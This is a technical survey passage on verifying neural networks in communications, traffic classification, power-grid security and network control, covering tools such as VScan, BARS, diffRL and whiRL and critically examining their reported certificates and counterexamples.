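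*A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks* (Shen and Li, 2025) verifies neural channel decoders, which recover transmitted data from a noisy signal. It uses interval analysis to cover attacks within a specific power range, and proposes the verified upper bound as a measure of how well a decoder withstands them. Interval analysis keeps a separate range for each value, so it ignores that energy used on one value is no longer available for another. A poor bound may therefore reflect the method rather than the decoder. Attacks can help show which is responsible. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) searches for harmful signals inside an L2 ball, using some perturbations tailored to one received signal and others meant to work on any. If such a search comes close to the verified bound, the bound is nearly exact.

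Le and colleagues verified a decoder that reconstructs images from radio symbols, each a complex number. Noise disturbs each symbol separately, and the receiver's imperfect channel estimate also rotates all the symbols by the same unknown angle. A box bounds the real and imaginary parts of each symbol separately, so for a decoder with 256 symbols, it treats this one unknown angle as 512 independent errors.

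Le and colleagues made the rotation an input by placing a layer in front of the decoder that multiplies every symbol by the same complex number h. If the rotation is at most δ in either direction, the real part of h lies between cos δ and 1 and the imaginary part between −sin δ and sin δ. Each query fixes the transmitted symbols, so the layer is linear in h and adds no error of its own.

With angles of up to 10 degrees, they ran 350 checks of whether the average pixel error stays below a threshold, using thresholds from 0.25 to 0.40 on a scale of 0 to 1. Separate rotations gave 19 certificates and the shared rotation gave 192. Both results are for a decoder that Le and colleagues had retrained to be less sensitive to its inputs, and neither encoding certified anything for the original decoder. The same method would be harder to apply to Pensieve. An engineer could make download time the input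 and add a layer that computes throughput from it, but that layer would have to divide by the time, which is a nonlinear operation.

Random noise has no maximum, so the engineer has to choose a cutoff. Le and colleagues give the example of three standard deviations, which covers 99.7 per cent of the noise on each axis, and they warn that this percentage does not apply to all axes jointly. With 512 independent values, all of them stay within the limit in only about 25 per cent of transmissions. A ball fits this kind of noise much better than a box. A ball with a radius of 25 standard deviations contains all 512 errors more than 99.9 per cent of the time, while the corners of the three-deviation box are 68 standard deviations from its centre.

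Le and colleagues also sent ten images 30 times each between two software-controlled radios. The worst average pixel error was 0.082, and the largest certified bound was 0.128. They set the angle limit at the 99th percentile of measurements on the same link, so a small share of real rotations fell outside it. The test supports the channel model for ten images at one operating point.

*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) considers a deliberate attacker. A transmitter sends a short list of features instead of an image, and a classifier at the receiving end labels the reconstructed image. The attacker does not know which image is being sent, so it uses a neural network to generate noise meant to disrupt any image. Le and colleagues require n² ≤ ρ for each noise value n. Because n is a single real number, this is the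 same as −√ρ ≤ n ≤ √ρ, so the set of allowed noise is a box, although the paper treats the limit as a quadratic constraint that many verifiers cannot handle. The limit caps the peak power on each feature, but the total energy can grow with the number of features.

The tool VScan computes the lowest and highest noise the generator can produce on each feature, then verifies the whole chain from encoder to classifier, allowing for blur and ordinary channel noise. These bounds include combinations of noise values that the generator cannot produce, so VScan tests whether the generator can reproduce a counterexample before accepting it. The certificates cover only the range of one trained generator, not every attacker with the same power.

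VScan certified about 44 per cent of 600 queries. On a separate set of 300, it certified 81 when the noise-to-signal ratio was −5 decibels and 35 when it was 5. The number of transmitted features mattered even more:

| Features | Certified | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

Sending fewer features makes the system easier to verify, but the results of Le and colleagues don't support their conclusion that it makes the system more secure. VScan found slightly more failures with 16 features than with 64, and with 64 almost all the other queries were left unresolved.

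### Traffic classifiers and intrusion detectors

A traffic classifier labels a flow, the sequence of packets between two endpoints, from features such as packet length and timing. An intrusion detector does the same to find attacks. In both cases, the attacker often sends the traffic and can shape it directly. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a certification method for such classifiers that works across model designs and flow representations. The paper divides the attacker's options into additive changes, such as padding or delaying packets, and discrete ones, such as inserting dummy packets.

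Padding can only lengthen a packet and delay can only make it later, so half of a symmetrical range around its original length or sending time is out of reach. Delays also link neighbouring features, since holding back one packet by 10 milliseconds lengthens the gap before it by 10 milliseconds and shortens the gap after it by the same amount. This relation is linear, so a MILP can represent it exactly by using the sending times as variables. Summary features raise the same problem as in video streaming, because the mean packet length times the number of packets must equal the total bytes, and this constraint is linear only if the number of packets is fixed.

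A box cannot usefully model packet insertion. If a classifier reads the first three packet lengths of a flow, and these are 1500, 60 and 1500 bytes, inserting one 60-byte dummy packet at the start changes its input to 60, 1500 and 60. Each value changes by 1,440 bytes, and a box wide enough to allow that would include almost any flow.

Senders can also split packets. Securitas, the system in *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (2026), combines splitting and insertion to protect users' privacy. It reduced the accuracy of traffic analysis by up to 95.89 per cent. Splitting makes packets shorter, so a certificate for padding and delay would not cover it.

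In 2023, Wang, Wang and colleagues addressed two other difficulties in *BARS Local Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Based Traffic Analysis Systems*: traffic features differ greatly in kind, and the models vary widely in design. BARS uses randomised smoothing, which needs only the classifier's outputs, not its internal structure. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. A small change to the original input only slightly shifts the distribution of the noisy copies, so it cannot change the label when a large majority of copies agree on it.

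In the standard form, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If one label wins with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

in the L2 norm can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. One σ for every feature would suit traffic data badly, since some features count bytes and others measure time. BARS therefore searches for a suitable shape and scale of noise.

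This certificate is probabilistic because the operator has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose all of 1,000 noisy copies of a flow receive the label "benign". If the true p were below 0.9931, the probability of this result would be less than about 0.001 (0.9931¹⁰⁰⁰). The operator can therefore use 0.9931 as a lower bound on p with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives R = 2.46σ. If σ is 10 milliseconds, the certificate covers a delay of 24 milliseconds to one packet, or of 2.4 milliseconds to each of 100 packets.

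The remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* describes 0.001 as a common choice for this risk. At that level, an operator who certified a million flows could get as many as 1,000 false certificates on average, whereas a MILP proof has no sampling error. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so the operator has to use the vote and run the classifier many times for each flow. The formula does not cover packet insertion, because Gaussian noise never adds or removes a packet. To cover it, the number of packets in the random copies would also have to vary.

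Operators can also make a classifier more robust without certifying it. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) reports a 52.7 per cent improvement in robustness with no loss of accuracy. Such a measured gain gives little information about robustness on any one flow, which a certificate is meant to establish.

### Power grids and true changes of state

In a power grid, the inputs vary because wind and demand differ from their forecasts. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis verified classifiers that judge whether a grid state is safe. In the simplest cases, a state is safe if no generator or line would exceed its limits even if one line failed. For this problem, they could compute the right answer by conventional methods and so measure how much impossible inputs distort a result.

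Generation has to equal demand. One generator makes up any difference, and although its output is not an input to the neural network, its limits restrict the inputs:

P_min ≤ total load − other generation − wind ≤ P_max

This constraint is linear. In a model grid with nine connection points (buses), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis searched for the highest wind output at which the neural network still classifies the grid as safe. The true maximum is 92.5 per cent of the wind farm's 300 MW. Without the constraint, the search returned 97.4 per cent, with the variable load and the other generators in the input at zero. The balancing generator would have had to absorb the wind power, which it cannot do. With the constraint, the search returned 90.3 per cent.

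The effect was larger in a grid with 162 buses. Starting from zero generation, which is unsafe, the inputs had to move 59.4 per cent of the input range without the constraint, and 65.2 per cent with it, before the network first classified the state as safe. The true distance is 66.2 per cent, so most of the apparent error came from impossible inputs rather than from the network.

If a perturbation pushes the grid across its real security limit, the classification should change. To check whether changed classifications were correct, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis ran the conventional calculation on the perturbed inputs. In a 14-bus grid, reducing all four inputs by 0.5 per cent of their range changed the classification from safe to unsafe, but the calculation showed that the grid was still safe. The calculation takes about 0.22 seconds per state in that grid, compared with 0.00007 seconds for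 the neural network. That is slow for screening large numbers of states but manageable for the few that a solver returns. Pensieve has no equivalent calculation, so an engineer who finds that a perturbation changes the bit rate has to judge separately whether the new choice is worse.

On the 162-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found that perturbations of up to 10 per cent could falsely change the classification of 129 of 3,000 test states, or 4.3 per cent. The real share may be higher because the solver returns only one perturbed input per state. If that input crosses the true limit, the new classification is correct, but another input in the same set could still mislead the classifier.

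## Verifying ranges of inputs instead of single points

Each value of ε* so far applies to only one measured input, and a running controller rarely receives exactly the same input twice. In the toy controller, the decision at a throughput of 0.6 and a buffer level of 0.5 withstands any attack power below 0.133. If the next measurements are 0.5 and 0.4, the controller still picks the high bit rate, but the margin is only 0.1 and ε* falls to 0.033. A certificate around the first input at ε = 0.12 also covers the second input, so it proves that the controller picks the high bit rate there, but it doesn't show how much noise that second decision can withstand.

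Certifying more single points is not a practical way to cover every possible input. Dethise and colleagues found that an attacker who controls all 25 Pensieve inputs needs a power of 0.081 to change one particular decision. A certificate for perturbations just below that power covers about 16 per cent of each input's range. Covering the whole input space with boxes of this size would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ certificates, even if every decision were equally stable.

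An engineer also has to write each point into the query. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) introduce their specification language with a sample query that sets the original input to (1, 0) and the original output to 0. The query lets each input move by 0.01 or 0.1 and requires the output to stay within 0.2 of its original value. To check another input, the engineer has to supply new constants for both the input and the output.

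Huang, Lin and colleagues published the UINT framework in 2023. Zangooei and colleagues group it with the two 2021 studies as a tool for checking properties around concrete inputs. Yang and colleagues list it among verifiers that are hard to reuse and handle few types of property.

Verifying ranges was not new in 2026, since Dethise and colleagues had already proved that 1200 kbps never has the highest score across a range of conditions. They named the action in advance, which is impossible in a robustness query over a range because the original decision varies with the input. Zangooei and colleagues' tool, diffRL, solves this problem by comparing two decisions of the same controller.

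### Comparing two decisions

A symbolic property in diffRL has the form

for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here X is the range of inputs, π(x) is the number of the action the controller selects at x, and s is the change to the input, with lower and upper limits on each component. The function f compares the two actions, and d is the tolerance.

For robustness, every sᵢ may lie between −ε and ε, and f(y, z) = |y − z|. Monotonicity means that the action moves only in the expected direction when an input rises or falls. For an action that should rise with input i, only sᵢ may differ from zero, it lies between 0 and ε, and f(y, z) = y − z measures how far the action falls. (The paper prints z − y here, which would limit rises instead of falls. Its list of forbidden pairs for Pensieve fits y − z.)

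Zangooei and colleagues checked robustness and two monotonicity properties for each of three controllers:

| Controller | Property | Change to the input | Unwanted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Capacity utilization | Throughput rises | Much lower bit rate |
| Pensieve | Rebuffering avoidance | Buffer level rises | Much lower bit rate |
| CMARS | Contention-aware allocation | Demand from other services rises | Much larger allocation |
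| CMARS | Channel compensation | Signal quality falls | Much smaller allocation |
| Aurora | Ack-driven capacity utilization | Share of packets acknowledged rises | Switch from speeding up to slowing down |
| Aurora | Latency-aware capacity utilization | Latency falls | Switch from speeding up to slowing down |

To specify any of these properties, an engineer needs to know only which direction the action should move, not the right action for any input. The actions must have a natural order, however. A controller that picks one of several machines for a job has no "lower" action, so Zangooei and colleagues leave such controllers to future work.

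Robustness over a range X needs a tolerance for changes in the controller's action. If a controller uses two different actions within X, there is a boundary between them where the margin is zero and an arbitrarily small change in the input changes the action. Every such controller would therefore fail the property if the tolerance were zero. The tolerance permits moves between neighbouring bit rates while still forbidding large jumps.

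Monotonicity can hold without a tolerance. Wherever the toy controller picks the high bit rate, its first hidden unit is on, so the margin rises with throughput, and higher throughput never makes the controller switch to the low bit rate anywhere in the range. This kind of property can also be proved by checking only small steps. If no throughput rise of 0.01 lowers the bit rate, no larger rise does, because a large rise is a series of small ones.

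That argument fails once a tolerance is added. Zangooei and colleagues set ε = 0.01 for every property and gave Pensieve a tolerance of d = 3 levels. A controller could therefore pass their monotonicity check while stepping down one level at a time from 4300 to 300 kbps as throughput climbed, provided it never dropped three levels within a rise of 0.01. The checks on Pensieve detect sudden drops, and a certificate does not prove that the bit rate generally rises with throughput. With the same ε and d, robustness is the stronger property, because it already covers raising one input by 0.01.

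### Splitting the comparison into pairs of actions

Verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN work best when the query states which output should have the highest score. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) instead used integer variables to let the solver work out the action. It combined two copies of the network in one large MILP and compared their action numbers. The specialized verifiers' interfaces did not accept these variables, so only Gurobi could run the queries. Gurobi took 0.87 seconds for a controller with two hidden layers of 32 units, but hours for wider networks.

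diffRL keeps the two copies and removes the integer action numbers. The first copy receives x and the second receives x + s. For each pair of actions (a, b) that would violate the property, diffRL asks whether some permitted x and s satisfy both of these conditions:

- at x, action a scores at least as high as every other action;
- at x + s, action b scores at least as high as every other action.

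Both conditions are linear in the scores. Every violation involves some forbidden pair, so proving all the pairs impossible proves the property, and a solution for any one of them is a counterexample. The decomposition is exact except for ties. It requires many queries, and each one is large because two copies of the full-size Pensieve contain 1,792 hidden units.

With six bit rates and d = 3, these are the forbidden drops:

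| Bit rate at x | Forbidden bit rates at x + s | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4300 kbps | 1200, 750, 300 | 3 |
| 2850 kbps | 750, 300 | 2 |
| 1850 kbps | 300 | 1 |

Each monotonicity property therefore needs six queries. Robustness also forbids the six opposite jumps, so it needs 12 queries. In general, n actions have (n − d)(n − d + 1)/2 drops of d levels or more.

These counts conflict with the paper's definition of a violation as a change of more than d levels. Under that definition, only three pairs of Pensieve bitrates would count, those with drops of four or five levels. Zangooei and colleagues list six pairs, including drops of exactly three levels, so the results concern changes of d or more. A certificate for Pensieve therefore rules out a drop from 4300 to 1200 kbps but not one from 4300 to 1850 kbps.

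The printed conditions also allow ties. If two actions share the highest score at x, both copies have the same tie when s = 0, and the query has a solution although nothing has changed. In the toy controller, the two bit rates tie at a throughput of 0.467 and a buffer level of 0.367, so a solver could report that higher throughput causes a switch from the high bit rate to the low one, although the controller never does this.

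Ties do little harm to a robustness result, because a tiny change near the tie normally does produce the jump. For monotonicity, a tie can be wrongly reported as a violation, since rising throughput may cross the boundary in the right direction. An engineer can avoid this by requiring a to beat b at x by a small fixed margin, but the check then leaves out decisions with a smaller margin. The diffRL code may already exclude ties in a way the formula does not show.

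### Pensieve

Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, one with hidden layers of 128 units (103,174 parameters) and one with hidden layers of 64 units (27,142 parameters). They saved each controller before training and at five later points, up to 150,000 steps. They ran the queries over the middle 60 to 100 per cent of each input's range, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. Marabou could not process the way Pensieve splits its inputs, so they used Gurobi and α,β-CROWN.

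The counts that Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) publish for the larger controller at the end of training include these:

| Property | Share of each range | Certified | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffering avoidance | 80% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rebuffering avoidance | 100% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Robustness | 80% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Robustness | 100% | 4 | 2 | 6 |

By these counts, the trained controller fails both properties at both settings, unless the rebuffering counterexample is a tie. The certified pairs are still useful because each one rules out a particular jump in bitrate. For example, an operator who is mainly worried about a drop from 4300 to 300 kbps needs the result for that pair.

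More training generally helped. For capacity utilization, the larger controller had more violations early on and more certified pairs later. But a few violations remained at the end, and some pairs that the solvers had certified became unsafe after further training. An operator who retrains a controller therefore has to verify it again.

The verifier left about 45 per cent fewer capacity utilization queries undecided for the smaller controller, and the two controllers earned almost the same reward throughout training. Mao and colleagues had also found that 64 units did as well as 128. Engineers who plan to verify a similar controller have good reason to start with the smaller network.

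The capacity utilization query is also somewhat artificial, because it raises the measured throughput but leaves the download times unchanged. A more realistic query would allow throughput only to rise and download times only to fall. diffRL's formula can express this, and there would still be six queries.

### How much of the input space a range covers

Zangooei and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of each input's range that a query includes. The term can mislead, because the share of the whole input space that a query includes is the product of these individual shares. A query that includes 60 per cent of each of Pensieve's 25 input ranges includes only 0.6²⁵, or about three millionths, of the input space. At 80 per cent per input, it includes 0.4 per cent.

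The paper describes six of the inputs as showing which bit rates are available, and it assumes that every bit rate is available. If the queries therefore hold those six inputs constant, the other 19 vary, and the 60 per cent box contains about 0.006 per cent of the space of those 19 inputs.

A box that spans 60 per cent of each of the 25 input ranges covers far more than a point property does. Letting each input vary around a single point by up to 1 per cent of its range in either direction gives a box with 0.02²⁵ of the volume of the full input space. The 60 per cent box is about 10³⁷ times as large.

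Volume is also a poor measure of how useful a certificate is in practice, since real measurements cluster in some parts of the input space and never reach others. The share of logged inputs that fall inside the box would be a better measure for an operator, and a short script can compute it.

The location of the box matters as much as its size. The 60 per cent setting drops the lowest and highest fifth of every range. If a player can buffer 60 seconds of video, this excludes every state with less than 12 seconds buffered, including the nearly empty buffers that matter for avoiding rebuffering. It also excludes every state where the last chunk's bit rate was 300, 750 or 4300 kbps. An engineer would learn more from a box around risky conditions, such as a low buffer and slow recent downloads, than from the middle of every range.

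As with ε*, an engineer could use bisection to find the largest box that a solver can certify.

### CMARS

CMARS divides radio capacity among network slices, which are groups of users with similar service requirements. It takes 19 inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and allocates a number of resource units to one slice. Zangooei and colleagues tested four versions, with two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons and 15 or 30 possible allocations. They set d to 8 for the versions with 15 allocations, which gives 28 queries per monotonicity property, and to 16 for those with 30, which gives 105. Robustness requires twice as many queries.

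In the most striking counterexample, from the version with two layers and 30 allocations, CMARS allocates 3 units in a lightly loaded network with few active devices. Changing the inputs by at most 0.001 raises this to 29. In 2023, Zangooei and colleagues found a similar case in an earlier version, where a change of 0.0001 moved the allocation by 16 units.

With so little traffic, the extra units may not affect other slices at that moment, but CMARS is meant to keep resource use low. In a busier state, a version with 15 allocations cut a slice from 9 units to 1 after a small change. Some devices there had recently received less than their service agreement promised, so the cut could do more harm than the extra units.

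Gurobi settled every query for the two-layer versions, which makes their results the easiest to interpret:

| Property | Counterexamples, 15 allocations | Counterexamples, 30 allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Contention-aware allocation | 7 of 28 | 1 of 105 |
| Channel compensation | 7 of 28 | 1 of 105 |
| Robustness | 14 of 56 | 2 of 210 |

The version with 30 allocations almost never makes a forbidden jump, but the rare exceptions can be large, such as one from 3 to 29 units.

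The two monotonicity properties have equal counts, and the robustness count is exactly twice as high. Some doubling is expected because robustness forbids jumps in both directions, but it also lets all 19 inputs vary, which should expose additional pairs. Ties would explain the exact match, because a tie between two distant allocations satisfies the printed query for all three properties.

The match does not prove that this happened, because the boundary between two allocations may slope one way in one part of the range and the other way elsewhere, which would produce genuine violations of both monotonicity properties. Checking whether the two inputs in each counterexample differ, and whether the network then selects different actions, would show which counterexamples are genuine.

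The version with 15 allocations did much worse with a third layer. No solver certified any of its 56 robustness pairs, and Marabou found counterexamples to 41. This result supports Zangooei and colleagues' conclusion that deeper networks are not necessarily safer. It does not show that depth caused the failures, since they report one trained network per design and retraining the same design might give a different result.

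### Aurora

Aurora adjusts a sender's rate using three measurements: the latency relative to its recorded minimum, the share of packets acknowledged, and whether latency is rising or falling. Zangooei and colleagues used a version that reads the last three values of each, nine inputs in total. Its single output is the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Aurora draws a number from this distribution and raises the sending rate if it is positive or lowers the rate if it is negative.

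With only one output, diffRL needs no pairs of actions. For both monotonicity properties, it asks whether the mean can be at least 0.25 in the first copy and at most −0.25 in the second. At those limits, the first copy speeds up and the second slows down with a probability of

Φ(0.25/0.5)² ≈ 0.69² ≈ 0.48

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below z. (The paper gives about 40 per cent.) If both means were zero, chance alone would produce this combination 25 per cent of the time. The property therefore catches clear reversals and ignores smaller shifts. An operator who runs Aurora without random sampling would need a stricter limit, because the direction then changes whenever the mean crosses zero.

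Gurobi, Marabou and α,β-CROWN all certified both monotonicity properties and robustness over the middle 70 per cent of each range. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found a counterexample to each property, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN ran out of time.

The certified box contains 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, of the input space. Its location weakens the result further. If the share of acknowledged packets can range from 0 to 1, the middle 70 per cent runs from 0.15 to 0.85. That excludes every connection that loses less than 15 per cent of its packets, which includes nearly all healthy ones. The counterexamples at full range may lie in these ordinary conditions or in unrealistic ones, and an operator would have to look at the inputs to find out.

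### Comparing the solvers

For CMARS, Zangooei and colleagues ran all three solvers on the same queries. Each cell below gives the number of robustness pairs certified, refuted and undecided, in that order:

| Version of CMARS | Gurobi | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 15 allocations | 42, 14, 0 | 12, 13, 31 | 38, 10, 8 |
| Three layers, 15 allocations | 0, 24, 32 | 0, 41, 15 | 0, 17, 39 |
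| Three layers, 30 allocations | 189, 4, 17 | 169, 4, 37 | 186, 2, 22 |

Gurobi did best on the small two-layer network, and Marabou found the most counterexamples in the three-layer network with 15 allocations. α,β-CROWN certified more pairs than Marabou on two of the three network versions but found fewer counterexamples on all three. According to the paper's text, α,β-CROWN finished every query for the three-layer network with 30 allocations, but the published counts appear to leave 22 undecided.

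The solvers also complemented each other on Pensieve. For capacity utilization, about 60 per cent of the resolved queries for the larger controller and 35 per cent for the smaller were settled by only one of the two solvers. Running both therefore left far fewer queries unresolved than running either alone.

α,β-CROWN probably had a handicap. The only hardware that Zangooei and colleagues list is an Intel Xeon processor, and α,β-CROWN owes much of its speed to graphics processors. If they ran it without one, a GPU might let it settle many of the queries on which it timed out. Their results are good evidence for using several solvers on an ordinary server, but weak evidence about which solver is best.

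Zangooei and colleagues also found that α,β-CROWN performed better when it split input ranges rather than hidden units. It also improved when it used the conditions on the scores to tighten the bounds inside the network. The existing method did this only when splitting hidden units, so they extended the tool to do it when splitting inputs. An engineer who runs an unmodified verifier on diffRL's queries may therefore see more timeouts.

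The total computing time is acceptable for a check that an operator runs once per trained controller. If all 210 robustness queries for CMARS with 30 allocations reached the 600-second limit, one solver would need 35 hours. Pensieve's 12 queries would take at most two hours.

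## Verifying sequences of decisions in a changing network

Certificates for single decisions can sometimes cover a whole run. Suppose an attacker can falsify a video player's measurements but cannot change the network, the buffer or the video itself. Let p₁, p₂, … be the true inputs in a run without the attack, and suppose that ε* at each of them exceeds the largest perturbation the attacker can make. The false input at the first step is then close enough to p₁ that the controller selects the same action as it would without the attack. The same action in the same network leads to the same next state, so the true input at the second step is still p₂. By induction, the attack never changes the actions or the true states.

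The argument assumes that the controller doesn't choose at random and that nothing else in the system reacts to the false readings. Each certificate also has to cover the measurement history. A false throughput reading stays in Pensieve's input for eight chunks, so verification against a one-step attack requires certificates for eight decisions.

Nobody can establish the condition in advance for every possible run, because ε* drops to zero at the boundary between two actions, but an operator can check a particular run from its log. The log contains only the reported inputs, but if each lies within ε of the true input, a certificate of radius ε around the reported input also covers the true one. Such a certificate for every logged input therefore shows that the attack had no effect in that run.

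Changing one decision in a sequence can invalidate the certificates for later ones. For example, an attacker with a power of 0.05 over all inputs cannot change the first of Dethise and colleagues' two Pensieve decisions (ε* = 0.081) but can change the second (ε* = 0.042). The player then downloads a different chunk and its buffer develops differently, so certificates for the original states no longer apply.

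### When the attacker changes the network itself

An attacker who drops packets or congests a link changes the true state. Even if the controller selects the same action at first, the next state is different, so the induction fails at its second step.

Suppose the toy controller starts at a throughput of 0.6 and a buffer level of 0.5, and an attacker slows the link so that throughput falls to 0.5 and each chunk drains the buffer by 0.06:

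| Chunk | Throughput | Buffer | Margin of the high bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | −0.06 |

Each reading changes by at most 0.1 from one chunk to the next, which is less than the first decision's ε* of 0.133. But the changes add up, and the controller switches to the low bit rate at the third chunk.

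The switch is also the right response to a draining buffer, so stability is the wrong requirement for this attacker. An engineer has to specify what the controller should do over a sequence of states and how the network can respond to each action.

### How whiRL checks a run

whiRL, the tool that Eliyahu and colleagues built in 2021, combines a neural network verifier with model checking, a method for verifying systems that move from state to state. Its user supplies four things besides the neural network:

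- The states, which are all the inputs the controller could receive, with a lower and an upper limit on each number.
- The initial states, given by a condition I(x).
- The transition relation T(x, x′), which is true if the system can move from x to x′ in one step.
- The requirement, given either as bad states B(x) that the system must never enter or as good states G(x) that it must eventually reach.

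Engineers call the first kind of requirement a safety property and the second a liveness property. One safety property for Aurora, the congestion controller, is that it slows down whenever it detects heavy packet loss. One liveness property is that it eventually speeds up if conditions stay excellent.

The transition relation is the hardest part to write. Like a perturbation set, it can safely include behavior the real system cannot produce, though some counterexamples will then be impossible in practice. If it omits something the real system can do, a certificate may be false.

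The relation between consecutive inputs is easier to write when each input is a history of measurements. The version of Aurora in this study reads its last ten measurements, each consisting of three numbers. The next input must contain the nine most recent of these, shifted by one place, plus one new measurement. Five consecutive inputs contain 150 numbers, but because they overlap, they hold only 14 separate measurements, or 42 numbers, which leaves the solver far less to search.

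whiRL then applies bounded model checking, which looks for violations in runs of k states. For a safety property, the query asks whether states x₁, …, xₖ exist such that

I(x₁), and T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i from 1 to k − 1, and B(xᵢ) for at least one i

whiRL places k copies of the neural network side by side, adds the transition relation as constraints between them, and passes the result to Marabou as one large network. If the controller has n hidden units, the worst-case number of on-off patterns grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora has only 48 hidden units, but eight copies have 384.

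A liveness violation is an infinite run that never reaches a good state, so a finite query cannot encode all of it. whiRL searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, since the system could then repeat that loop forever. This search misses violations that never return to exactly the same state, and there may be many of these when inputs are real-valued. It also cannot work for Pensieve, whose input includes the number of chunks left, so no state ever repeats. For Pensieve, whiRL uses "bounded liveness" and checks whether the controller can go a set number of steps without reaching a good state.

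### What whiRL found

The Aurora requirements apply when latency stays within 1 per cent of its minimum and barely changes. "Excellent" conditions also have no packet loss, while under "heavy loss" Aurora sends at least twice as many packets as arrive. These conditions must hold for all ten measurements in the history.

| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually changes | No violation for k up to 10 |
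| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, the rate falls at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, the rate eventually falls | No violation for k up to 8, timeout at 9 and 10 |
| Pensieve | With fast downloads, it does not stream the whole video at the lowest bit rate | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | With slow downloads and a nearly empty buffer, it eventually picks the lowest bit rate | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |
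| DeepRM | Four requirements on when to schedule a job and when to wait | One proved, three violated at k = 1 |

The second Aurora result is the most serious. In the counterexample, Aurora keeps reducing its rate on a perfect link until it reaches the minimum and stays there. The first result does not rule this out, because a controller that keeps slowing down is still changing its rate.

Together, the two results probably imply that Aurora slows down after every run of ten identical excellent measurements, not just in one case. In the formula that Eliyahu and colleagues give, a loop with k = 2 is a single state that leads back to itself, so all ten measurements in it are identical. If k has this meaning in the experiments, the first result means that Aurora's output is never exactly zero on such histories, and the second that it is zero or negative on at least one. A ReLU network's output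 changes continuously with its input, so it cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero. The output must therefore be negative on all of these histories.

The Pensieve violations are complete videos of 12 to 36 seconds in which every chunk after the first has the lowest bit rate, although downloads were fast enough for a higher one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve learned to be too cautious because its reward penalizes stalls heavily. They also repeated the checks during training. The Aurora requirements that held at the end already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held, so longer training of the same kind would probably not have fixed them.

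These results apply to modified controllers. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLUs in place of its smooth activation functions, and they trained versions of Pensieve and DeepRM that always take the action with the highest score.

For the fourth Aurora requirement, solving time grew quickly with k. Queries took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8, and at 9 the solver reached its 24-hour limit. Even a result for k = 10 would have covered only loops of that length, and real connections and videos involve far more decisions.

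### Proofs for runs of any length

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present whiRL 2.0, which adds a method called k-induction. Bounded model checking starts from the initial states and looks k states ahead. k-induction instead considers any k consecutive states, wherever in a run they occur. For a liveness property, it asks whether states x₁, …, xₖ exist such that

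T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i from 1 to k − 1, and no xᵢ is good

If the answer is no, every stretch of k states in every run contains a good one, so the property holds for runs of any length. If the answer is yes, the result is inconclusive, because the system might never reach the first state of that stretch. whiRL 2.0 then increases k and tries again. For a safety property, it checks whether a stretch of k states can end in a bad one, and uses bounded model checking to rule out bad states near the start of a run. The tool alternates between the two methods until one gives a conclusive result or time runs out.

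The toy controller can serve as an example. Suppose throughput may take any value from 0.6 to 1 at each step, and each chunk at the low bit rate adds at least 0.12 to the buffer. The requirement is that the controller eventually picks the high bit rate. With throughput in this range, it picks the low one only if

x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1.2

so the buffer level x₂ can be at most 0.3. Three low choices in a row are possible, with a throughput of 0.6 and buffer levels of 0, 0.12 and 0.24. A fourth would need a buffer level of at least 0.36, which is too high. The query for k = 4 therefore has no solution, and the controller picks the high bit rate at least once in any four consecutive decisions, on every run, however long.

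Amir and colleagues proved with k = 5 that Aurora's sending rate eventually falls when packet loss is heavy. The proof took about four and a half hours and settles a requirement that whiRL could only check up to k = 8. It also shows that Aurora must slow down at least once in any five consecutive decisions under these conditions. But the proof covers only extreme conditions, in which at least half the packets are lost throughout and there is almost no queueing delay, so it does not apply to a link that loses 10 per cent.

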